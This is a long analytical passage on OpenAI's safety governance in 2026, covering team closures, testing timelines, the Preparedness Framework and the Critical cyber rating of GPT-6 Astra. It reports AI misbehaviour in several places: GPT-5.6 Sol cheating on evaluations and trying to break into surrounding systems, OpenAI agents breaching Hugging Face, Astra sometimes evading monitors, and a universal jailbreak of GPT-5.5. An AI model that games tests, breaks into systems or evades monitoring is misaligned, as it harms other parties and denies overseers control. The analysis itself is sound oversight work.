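Both accounts could be largely true. Outside investigators often need information that a company would prefer to keep private, so an employee who answers their questions may help the investigation and also break a company rule. Companies that build advanced AI also have good reasons to guard their secrets, including the risk that someone will copy a dangerous model. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the three shared, what the policy said, and whether a manager had approved the contact, and neither side has published enough to judge. OpenAI may be withholding details out of ordinary discretion about former employees, but the public then has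 to take the company's word for the most important fact.

The effect on other employees depends less on who was right. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reported this effect. The fear is reasonable, because someone who learns that a colleague lost a job over conversations with an evaluator, but not which part was unacceptable, will probably tell the next evaluator less. OpenAI could reduce that risk without discussing the three cases by telling its staff exactly what they may share and who can give permission.

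The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments on 16 November, it chose METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The program's rules cover assessors' discussions with employees and how disputes are settled. OpenAI invited METR back six weeks after the firings, which is some evidence that it objected to how the researchers handled information rather than to outside scrutiny itself.

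David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned within days of the first report of the firings and called for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

### The reporting lines in December 2026

The public accounts from July and August give this chain of responsibility for the safety of OpenAI's models, starting from the top:

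1. Mark Chen is the chief research officer.
2. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, reports to Chen.
3. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, reports to Glaese.
4. The research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement report to Jain.

It isn't entirely clear whether Jain's appointment is still interim. In July OpenAI made Jain interim head of Safety Systems, and The Next Web reported that the company was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke. A month later the spokesperson who denied the closure of Preparedness called Jain "our head of safety". OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent by then, or the spokesperson may have just left out "interim".

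Scandinaro may be the research leader for self-improvement, since the subject matches, but OpenAI didn't name the people in those posts. It hasn't publicly named a new head of Preparedness either.

Some related work is done outside this reporting chain, such as that of Dean Ball's Strategic Futures team, which reports to Jason Kwon. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's side of the company and does not answer to Chen or Glaese, so the July merger did not put every safety check under the head of research.

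## Was it a routine reorganization or a change in how OpenAI handles safety?

OpenAI called the end of Mission Alignment a routine reorganization. Panda wrote that it signaled how quickly the company's priorities were changing. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, saw it as one of several signs that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products.

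The best case for OpenAI's explanation is that the team was small, with about seven members, and had little to do with whether a model was safe to release. Nobody has described a launch it could have stopped. Its leader got a related job, Platformer reported transfers rather than resignations, and technical alignment researchers continued their work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI also hired a new head of Preparedness the month the news broke.

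Critics' best argument is that Mission Alignment was the only group Altman had asked to look after the conduct of the whole company, and OpenAI closed it a few months after a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Each closure may have had an innocent explanation, but a company can make safety a lower priority through a series of small decisions without announcing it.

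If the change was routine, the team's work should have continued, its members should have similar jobs, and OpenAI should dissolve teams outside safety about as readily. If OpenAI's priorities changed, safety work should have lost something measurable, such as staff, computing power, time for testing, or authority to delay a product. Both could be true, because a company might constantly reorganize all its teams and also put less effort into safety.

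### Other teams that OpenAI folded into larger ones

OpenAI also broke up teams that had nothing to do with safety. In April 2026, about two months after the news about Mission Alignment, it split up OpenAI for Science, a division that built AI tools for researchers. A spokesperson said the division's work would move directly into the model development, product and infrastructure groups (Quartz, 2026). Prism, the division's research tool, and its team moved to the coding product Codex, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*.

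Kevin Weil, who founded the division, announced his departure that day. So did Bill Peebles, who led the Sora video app until OpenAI shut it down the month before. Peebles argued that research like Sora's needs protection from a company's main product priorities. Safety researchers had made almost the same complaint, so at OpenAI the complaint isn't limited to safety research.

These changes support OpenAI's explanation. A specialized group stopped operating separately, larger teams took over its work, and the company described the result as closer integration. OpenAI has since used similar language about its safety teams. Altman also told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, TNW reported in August. That policy would lead the company to close small teams of many kinds.

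The comparison is less helpful in explaining why OpenAI closed Mission Alignment. Sora was using roughly $1 million of computing power a day, by a TechCrunch estimate that Quartz cites, and OpenAI wanted those resources for other things. Mission Alignment's seven people mostly organized events and wrote about AI's effects, so they can't have used much computing power. Prism was a product with users, so OpenAI also had an obvious place to move it. If executives saw Mission Alignment as a side quest too, the closure was routine in that OpenAI treated the team like any other, but it was also a judgment about how much the mission work mattered.

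Comparing how often OpenAI dissolves safety teams and other teams would help answer this question, but no public count exists for either group. Suppose it had 10 safety teams and 100 others in early 2024, and has since dissolved 3 of the safety teams. If it also dissolved 30 of the others, the rate would be 30% for both, and safety teams would have been treated no differently. If it dissolved only 5 of the others, a safety team would have been six times as likely to be dissolved. The press is also much more likely to report the end of a safety team than that of, say, a billing team, so counting headlines would exaggerate the difference.

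OpenAI's explanation also depends on its claim that the members moved to similar work. At least some of the work continued, including Achiam's on international security. But the company didn't disclose which teams the others joined or which of their projects survived, and Panda noted that it wasn't clear whether Achiam would get a new team. After the earlier closure of AGI Readiness, its economists kept working on the same subject, but Rosie Campbell found no job in which to continue her work.

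The reassignments may well have been as routine as OpenAI says. Companies seldom announce minor changes or publish where seven employees went. But outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's claim that the employees moved to similar work, and whether the team's function was moved or ended depends mainly on whether that claim is true.

### Was Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment?

Some of the case against OpenAI rests on the mistaken belief that Mission Alignment replaced the Superalignment team. In July 2026 The Next Web called Mission Alignment "Superalignment's successor", and Gizmodo wrote more cautiously that it "seems to have been". If that were true, OpenAI would have closed its main effort to control future AI, started again, and closed the replacement as well, which would be hard to call routine.

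But the two teams had very different jobs. Superalignment did technical research with large experiments, while Mission Alignment ran no known experiments and worked mainly on the company's mission and AI's effects on the world. The closest thing Superalignment has to a successor is the alignment researchers who stayed at OpenAI on other teams.

Mission Alignment is more plausibly a partial successor to AGI Readiness, because Brundage was arranging to hand some of his projects to Achiam when he left. Both teams were concerned with society and OpenAI's behavior, and neither depended on large experiments.

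Panda's claim that Mission Alignment was the second core safety unit OpenAI had disbanded has a related problem. If policy research and advice count as safety work, Mission Alignment was the third, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. If only technical work counts, Mission Alignment doesn't belong on the list. It comes second only if someone counts it but leaves out AGI Readiness, most likely because its name includes the word "alignment."

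The corrected count rules out the most alarming version of the story, but critics still have a reasonable argument. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, which all spent much of their time on questions some distance from the next product, and kept teams that test and protect the models it is about to release. It seems to prefer safety work close to its products. Whether that means it cares less about safety depends on whether it is right that the way to make future systems safe is to learn from current ones.

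### The word "safely" in the mission statement

Ebrahim relied mainly on OpenAI's tax forms. American charities must describe their mission each year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. For 2022 and 2023, OpenAI wrote that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, it wrote only that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim considered this a significant change and mentioned the end of Mission Alignment alongside it. Ebrahim also wrote that the two boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission didn't mention safety. Gioino brought the concern to a wider audience in Fortune.

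"Safely" had not been there for long. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared every filing since 2016:

| Form for | What it said about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | OpenAI's own goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same goal, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
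| 2024 | Nothing |

The 2024 form was the first without any promise of safe AI. Every earlier filing included one in some form, though Gioino's article is wrong that they all used the word "safely".

OpenAI had, however, used the new wording publicly since at least 2018. Its Charter, a statement of principles published that April and covered in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), already gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI (2019) used nearly the same sentence when it created its for-profit subsidiary. For years, then, the company had a public version of its mission and a longer one on its tax forms. In 2025 it put the public version on the form, possibly just to make the two match.

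Both earlier documents, however, followed the short version of the mission with a promise about safety, while the tax form gives only the mission. The Charter says OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" and commits it to the research needed to make AGI safe. The 2019 sentence continues, "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

Fortune presented a quotation as OpenAI's answer to all this, in which the company says it "rephrased" its mission and changed the words "to serve the same goal". The quotation comes from a post about the company's structure that OpenAI (2024) published on 27 December, almost eleven months before the new form became public, and it describes the 2019 rewording. It is useful background, but it doesn't explain why the company took safety out of its tax filing.

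The deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI's attitude changed in 2025, because the company had been using the shorter sentence since 2018. Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger. Under the restructuring agreement, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. In a future dispute over what the mission requires, critics would have less to cite because the sentence doesn't mention safety. They could still argue that a dangerous product doesn't benefit all of humanity, and the agreement separately gives the foundation's safety committee power over releases, so the omission probably matters less in practice than it seems to.

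The deletion of the other phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", may be more informative because it accompanied a change in the company itself. OpenAI removed the phrase from the filing at about the time it gave its investors ordinary shares with no cap on profits.

### Shorter safety testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut safety testing time, which is closer to what people worry about when they hear that a company cares less about safety. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the new o3 model, and people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated one current tester's view that the cut was "reckless" because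 more powerful models call for more caution.

To find out how dangerous a model could become if misused, testers can train it further on specialized material, such as biology data, and measure what it can do. This takes custom data, outside experts and computing power. OpenAI had promised to do such tests, but the Financial Times also reported that it had done them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, said that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after extra training, but gave no such result for newer models. A former employee also criticized the company for testing unfinished versions of models, since the public would get slightly different ones.

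OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, then head of Safety Systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation plausibly does save time, since a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model in an afternoon, and a company can reuse a test built for one model on the next. It helps much less with finding problems nobody has thought of, which human testers discover by trying things over several weeks.

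Public information on outside testers gives a partial check. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the figures that AI companies and evaluators had published, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. Outside experts could try versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. After that the periods were much shorter. METR tested several of OpenAI's models, which allows a comparison with the same tester throughout:

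| OpenAI model | Release | METR's time with it before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks |

METR's time with the models increased during the year the press reported the cuts. It had at least two weeks with o3, which some testers reportedly had for only days. Other testers may have had less time, and OpenAI's internal teams may have had a different schedule. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

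Testing periods had begun to shorten before Mission Alignment existed. METR's six days with o1-preview ended more than two weeks before Altman announced Achiam's team, and nobody has suggested that the team had any role in testing. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI put more weight on speed from 2024 onward, but they do little to show that anything in particular changed in February 2026.

Outside testers also had little time with Anthropic's models. By miclchen's figures, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks, and of these tests, only METR's work on GPT-5 may have come close. Competition among the companies probably explains much of the change, though each still chooses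 its own release dates.

The number of days is also a crude measure, because testers can learn more from a week with good access than from a month without it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called its evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". METR had examined the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

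METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following summer with access to the model's unedited reasoning, a version of the model without its usual guardrails, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. METR considered it a positive sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices that the company could detect and report the model's bad behavior. It also warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request.

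The same evaluation illustrates why newer models may need more testing time. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR didn't consider either figure robust. A week of testing that was enough for a simpler model may therefore not give a clear answer about a more capable one.

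OpenAI may release a model even when it is unclear whether its safeguards work. In six hours of expert work, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had hired confirmed this. But the institute couldn't verify the final version's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public anyway. Transformer added that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from doing the same.

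### Staff, computing power and authority

Comparing safety staff and computing power from year to year would most directly show whether safety became a lower priority, but OpenAI publishes neither figure. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff in May 2026 has no earlier equivalent, so it can't show a rise or a fall. The dispute over the 20% pledge concerned 2023 and 2024, when Superalignment very likely got much less computing power than its members expected. That is evidence of low priority, but it concerns a different team two years earlier.

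Authority is easier to observe, at least when someone uses it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's safety report, the model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company tightened security around the model and now requires it and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them.

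This delay is the best single piece of evidence against the view that safety had lost its influence. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in sales and about to go public, so delaying its best model was costly. The delay was fairly brief, though. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported on 3 September that the model would go first to businesses so they could fix their vulnerabilities. The Next Web (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

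TNW pointed out that OpenAI delayed the model just after it had reportedly closed Preparedness, and that the company hadn't said who made the decision. If the delay came from the new arrangement, it could still hold back a model at least once. But the decision may have come from executives who would have done the same under any structure, because a model that can break into well-protected systems on its own is an unusually obvious danger. The arrangement would face a harder test if specialists disagreed about a risk while a competitor was about to launch something better.

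### Pressure before a stock market listing

Critics often attribute the changes to money. OpenAI was planning a stock market listing that could value it at more than $1 trillion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. Lazarus (2026) reported in *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* that the listing was likely to happen in 2027. CTech reported that by August 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion, compared with an estimated $47 billion for Anthropic.

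Investors who pay a trillion dollars for a company expect it to grow very quickly, and each month a model is delayed gives customers a reason to try a rival's. A manager under that pressure will tend to keep teams that help launch products and lose patience with teams that raise general questions, even without deciding that safety doesn't matter. TNW added that a company preparing for a stock market listing has a strong incentive to look lean.

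Saving money can't have been much of a reason to close Mission Alignment. Even if each of its seven members cost OpenAI $2 million a year, a generous guess, the total would be $14 million, or about 0.1% of the $13.1 billion in revenue that OpenAI reported for 2025. It is more believable that OpenAI wanted to simplify the company or have fewer people whose job is to ask awkward questions, but no document or testimony links either motive to this team.

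A more serious problem is that the argument fits almost anything OpenAI might do. Closing a safety team can be explained as cutting costs before the listing, and opening one as reassuring investors. Commercial pressure can also favor safety, because a serious accident shortly before the listing could cost shareholders far more than a delayed launch. The Next Web reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and people who say its products harmed them or their relatives have sued it. OpenAI also chose to disclose the Hugging Face attack at a security conference, which it would hardly have done if it cared only about avoiding bad publicity.

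Commercial pressure is a good reason to look closely at OpenAI's decisions, and it makes the critics' explanation more likely than it would be for a charity with no investors. But the pressure alone doesn't show which decisions it changed. The reports of shorter testing come closer to linking it to a specific decision, because testers described a rush to release and the Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with its competitors.

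### The argument from departures

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Peter Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, built a careful argument on the idea that people who leave a company may know things outsiders don't. He published it in Lawfare five days after Leike explained his resignation, so it concerns Superalignment and the departures of 2024. People have made the same claim about every later exit, but Salib's version is still the best.

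Salib argued that the departures of Leike, Kokotajlo and others were themselves a warning. For a researcher who believes that AI could be catastrophic, he reasoned, OpenAI was probably the best place in the world to work. It had the most advanced models to study, excellent colleagues and enormous resources, and an employee there would be among the first to notice a dangerous system and raise the alarm. In his view, someone who really held that belief would leave only if it had become clear that OpenAI no longer supported the work.

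He then considered other explanations:

- **The work was no longer needed.** OpenAI might have solved the problem, or found that it couldn't build dangerously capable systems. Then Sutskever and Leike were defending an obsolete department. Salib found this implausible because both could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, and could have done it at OpenAI.
- **People inside the company had come to disagree about the risk.** Salib thought this possible but no comfort. A company that had called its own work an existential threat ten months earlier shouldn't disband the team responsible while its chief scientist and other experts were still worried.
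- **The talk of danger had always been marketing.** Salib pointed out that makers of dangerous products, such as cigarette companies, usually hide the danger. They don't tell customers that the product might kill everyone they know.

That left him with the conclusion that OpenAI was starting to behave like a normal company, one that puts profit before public safety.

The argument is strong in the case of Leike, who resigned in protest, gave specific reasons, and risked a lot of money by criticizing his employer. Fortune and The New Yorker later confirmed much of what he said about computing power. But Salib's claim that there could be only one reason to leave is too strong. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he could do similar research with similar resources, so he didn't give up the chance to work on the problem. His move is good evidence that he thought Anthropic was a better place to do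 that work, but this doesn't imply that OpenAI had abandoned safety. Brundage left partly to publish freely and Sutskever left for a project of his own, and neither accused OpenAI of abandoning safety at the time.

Salib also didn't consider that OpenAI might still have been trying to make AI safe but had changed its mind about how to do it. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike emphasized testing real systems, which suggests that this was at least part of the explanation. Even if they were wrong, that wouldn't show they had stopped taking the danger seriously.

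Leaving OpenAI has also become financially easier since 2024. Two former employees told Forlini that many people, including some outside the leadership, had made around $10 million by selling shares back through the company. Someone with that much money can leave because of boredom, exhaustion or an idea for a startup. In 2026 OpenAI lost executives from sales, products and science as well as safety, some of them for health reasons. Resignations are therefore harder to interpret now unless the people leaving explain them.

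Employees rarely explain in public why they are staying at a company, which biases the evidence toward those who leave. The public heard from several of the AGI safety staff whose exits Kokotajlo counted in 2024, but almost nothing from the 16 or so who remained. Some may have thought that OpenAI was doing well, while others may have agreed with Leike but hoped to change things from inside, or been waiting for their shares to vest. Their silence doesn't refute the complaints of those who left, but it makes those complaints a poor guide to what the whole group believed.

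TNW reported that Leike repeated his criticism to the Financial Times in August 2026, saying that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favor of "shiny products". He had left more than two years earlier and was working for OpenAI's main competitor. His account of 2024 is firsthand, but by 2026 he was a well-informed outsider with an interest in the matter.

Salib's argument hardly applies to Mission Alignment, because nobody is known to have resigned when the team closed. Achiam stayed for some months under a new title and left on friendly terms. By Salib's reasoning, a safety-minded person's decision to stay should count slightly in OpenAI's favor.

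## Who decides at OpenAI whether a model is safe enough to release?

OpenAI's management decides whether to release a model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises management, and the board can overrule management's decision. Safety teams supply much of the evidence, but none can veto a release. Closing a team can therefore make the evidence worse without changing who decides.

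OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other policies cover lesser harms, such as a chatbot giving one user bad medical advice. The framework tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

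### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for each of these dangers. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. In biology, for example, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or do all the engineering without a person.

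OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. It also needs them while developing a model rated Critical, even one it never plans to release, because a model that can break into well-protected computers is already dangerous on the company's own network.

A release under the framework goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model, often alongside outside organizations, and report on what it can do.
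2. The Safety Advisory Group considers whether the results amount to a High or Critical rating or call for more tests.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff add safeguards, try to break them, and write a report on how well they hold up.
4. The group reviews that report. According to AINews, it can recommend release, ask for stronger protections, or advise a delay.
5. Management makes the final decision. Under the framework this means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates.
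6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI expects its managers to act on the group's advice, but they don't have to. Their standard is also vague, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a number. Suppose the group thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that criminals would use a model to shut down a power grid, and considered that too high. Altman could accept that estimate, decide the risk was small enough, and release the model without breaking any rule.

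*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, which AINews considered a subtle but important shift.

### What changed after 2023

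OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The 2025 version was still in force when GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI's September announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), links to that version, and OpenAI rated its November models on the same scale.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI scored each model on a four-level scale from low to critical, then scored it again after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the second score was medium or lower. The 2025 rules have no second score. OpenAI rates what the model can do and then judges whether its safeguards are good enough. The difference may be small in practice, since scoring a model after safeguards also required judgment. But a fixed cutoff is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can see that a company broke its promise if it releases a model it scored above medium.

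The role of the Preparedness team also changed. In 2023 OpenAI assigned it by name to do the "on-the-ground work" of research, tests, monitoring and risk forecasts, and to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. In the 2025 version, the advisory group oversees the framework. That fits what a spokesperson said the same month, when several teams already shared the preparedness work. Since then, the procedure has still required people to run the tests and write the reports, but it has depended much less on their being in one team.

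OpenAI also removed persuasion, one of the original categories, from its list of dangers because it said the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. Under the 2023 rules, a model was critical in this category if its content could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, and such a model could plausibly do enormous damage. OpenAI put other dangers into "research categories", for which it was still developing tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists three of them: a model that copies itself, one that deliberately does badly on tests, and one that gets around safety measures.

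Nobody had to use the Critical rules in 2025. The critical post noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model covered by them, which it had to do sixteen months later.

### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can on its own find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

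On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for a final rating, the company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

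Astra was also delayed because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its systems more secure. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. This makes it harder to attribute the whole delay to the framework, because a company whose AI had just attacked another business would probably have stopped to fix its security under any rules.

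OpenAI tested Astra in several ways, which was sensible because each had a weakness. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of hacking ability, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different known flaw it remembered. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its experts also watched Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system in a laboratory. They gave it no ideas, and it succeeded against both.

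The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model could break into far more real products than GPT-5.6 Sol could. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating, which would have meant fewer obligations, but it chose Critical on 1 September. That counts in favor of the people who made the decision.

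In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. According to a short account in the system card, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient. This account matches the procedure, but it doesn't identify the person who decided, show whether the group had reservations, or mention the board's committee.

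### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI had to protect against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own. To guard against criminals, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added filters that block dangerous answers. Four private companies tried to get around these protections and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated searches did find new ones, which it says it addressed before release.

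To check whether Astra would attack on its own, OpenAI set up a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident. Models were given extremely hard hacking problems and had a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during more than half of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that not seeing failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

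The company also monitors Astra's reasoning for signs that the model is about to do something unauthorized. This safeguard was weaker for Astra than for the previous model. Astra writes down less of its reasoning, and when OpenAI's researchers told it to hide what it was doing, it could sometimes get past their monitors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but AISI had limited time and didn't test whether the model could do so.

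OpenAI considered the release justified because Astra was better behaved overall and monitoring was only an extra layer of protection. It said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not specify the limit. Reasonable people could have decided either way. A stronger Preparedness team might have argued for waiting, but the framework gave it no power to delay the release.

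### The British test

AISI's results from December support the rating. Its earlier simulated company networks had a weak point for the model to find. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-defended network with no deliberate way in, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12.

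The network was still easier to attack than a real one in some ways. Nobody was defending it, and a setup mistake gave the models some extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its results are therefore good evidence about what the models can do, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI was right to release them, because that depended on the safeguards.

Outside testers can have little time to influence a release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it on 17 November. The public learned the results two weeks later. By then OpenAI had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also rated it High in self-improvement, a level GPT-6 Astra had not reached.

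Outside testing can still change a model before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening when its outer filters were off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of these requests. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never at risk, but the fix restored a layer of protection. SecureBio first got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November.

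### What the board's committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns.

At that point OpenAI could have taken the power away again. This became much harder in October 2025, when the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring. Delaware is where OpenAI is incorporated, and California is where it has its headquarters and much of its charitable property. In return for not opposing the plan, they obtained several commitments about safety:

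- The committee stays with the nonprofit foundation.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the for-profit company's, where the chair can attend meetings as an observer.

The committee's most important power is to halt a release regardless of the thresholds. Without it, the committee could only check whether management had followed the framework. Kolter and his colleagues could have used this power to stop Astra because its reasoning had become harder to monitor, even if every rating and report was in order.

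It is hard to tell how often the committee has stopped or changed a release. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. If it never has, it may be working well, because managers try to fix problems before the committee sees them, or it may be too deferential. Its members have other jobs and rely heavily on OpenAI's staff for information, so they can act only on dangers that someone has found and reported to them.

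### California's law and the European code

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests models, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and what internal governance ensures that it does both. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

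The law lets OpenAI assign the work to any number of teams or to a committee, as long as the company follows its published framework. OpenAI may change the framework, but must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days. Breaking up the Preparedness team could have forced OpenAI to explain itself publicly if it had still been using its 2023 rules, which assigned the work to that team by name, but it has much less to explain under the 2025 version.

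Teams matter indirectly, because SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An employee moved to unrelated work in a reorganization might lose that protection.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more with internal organization. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed it in 2025, and companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. In the safety chapter, a company agrees to divide responsibility for severe risks among specific people. A board committee or independent body should oversee the risks, and the executives in charge of research and products should be responsible for the risks that their own work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor the whole process, and someone also has to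 audit it.

The EU will presume that a company meets this part of the code only if the monitoring executive is not also in charge of research or product development. OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 therefore raises a more serious question under the code than the dispute over Preparedness. Neither Mia Glaese, who is in charge of both, nor her manager, Mark Chen, seems to qualify. OpenAI may have given the role to somebody else, such as a senior lawyer, and the code allows other arrangements if a company can justify them. But if Glaese has the role, she has a stake in the research whose risks she is supposed to check.

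| Obligation | Named team? | Responsible person or body? | Published procedures? | Results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
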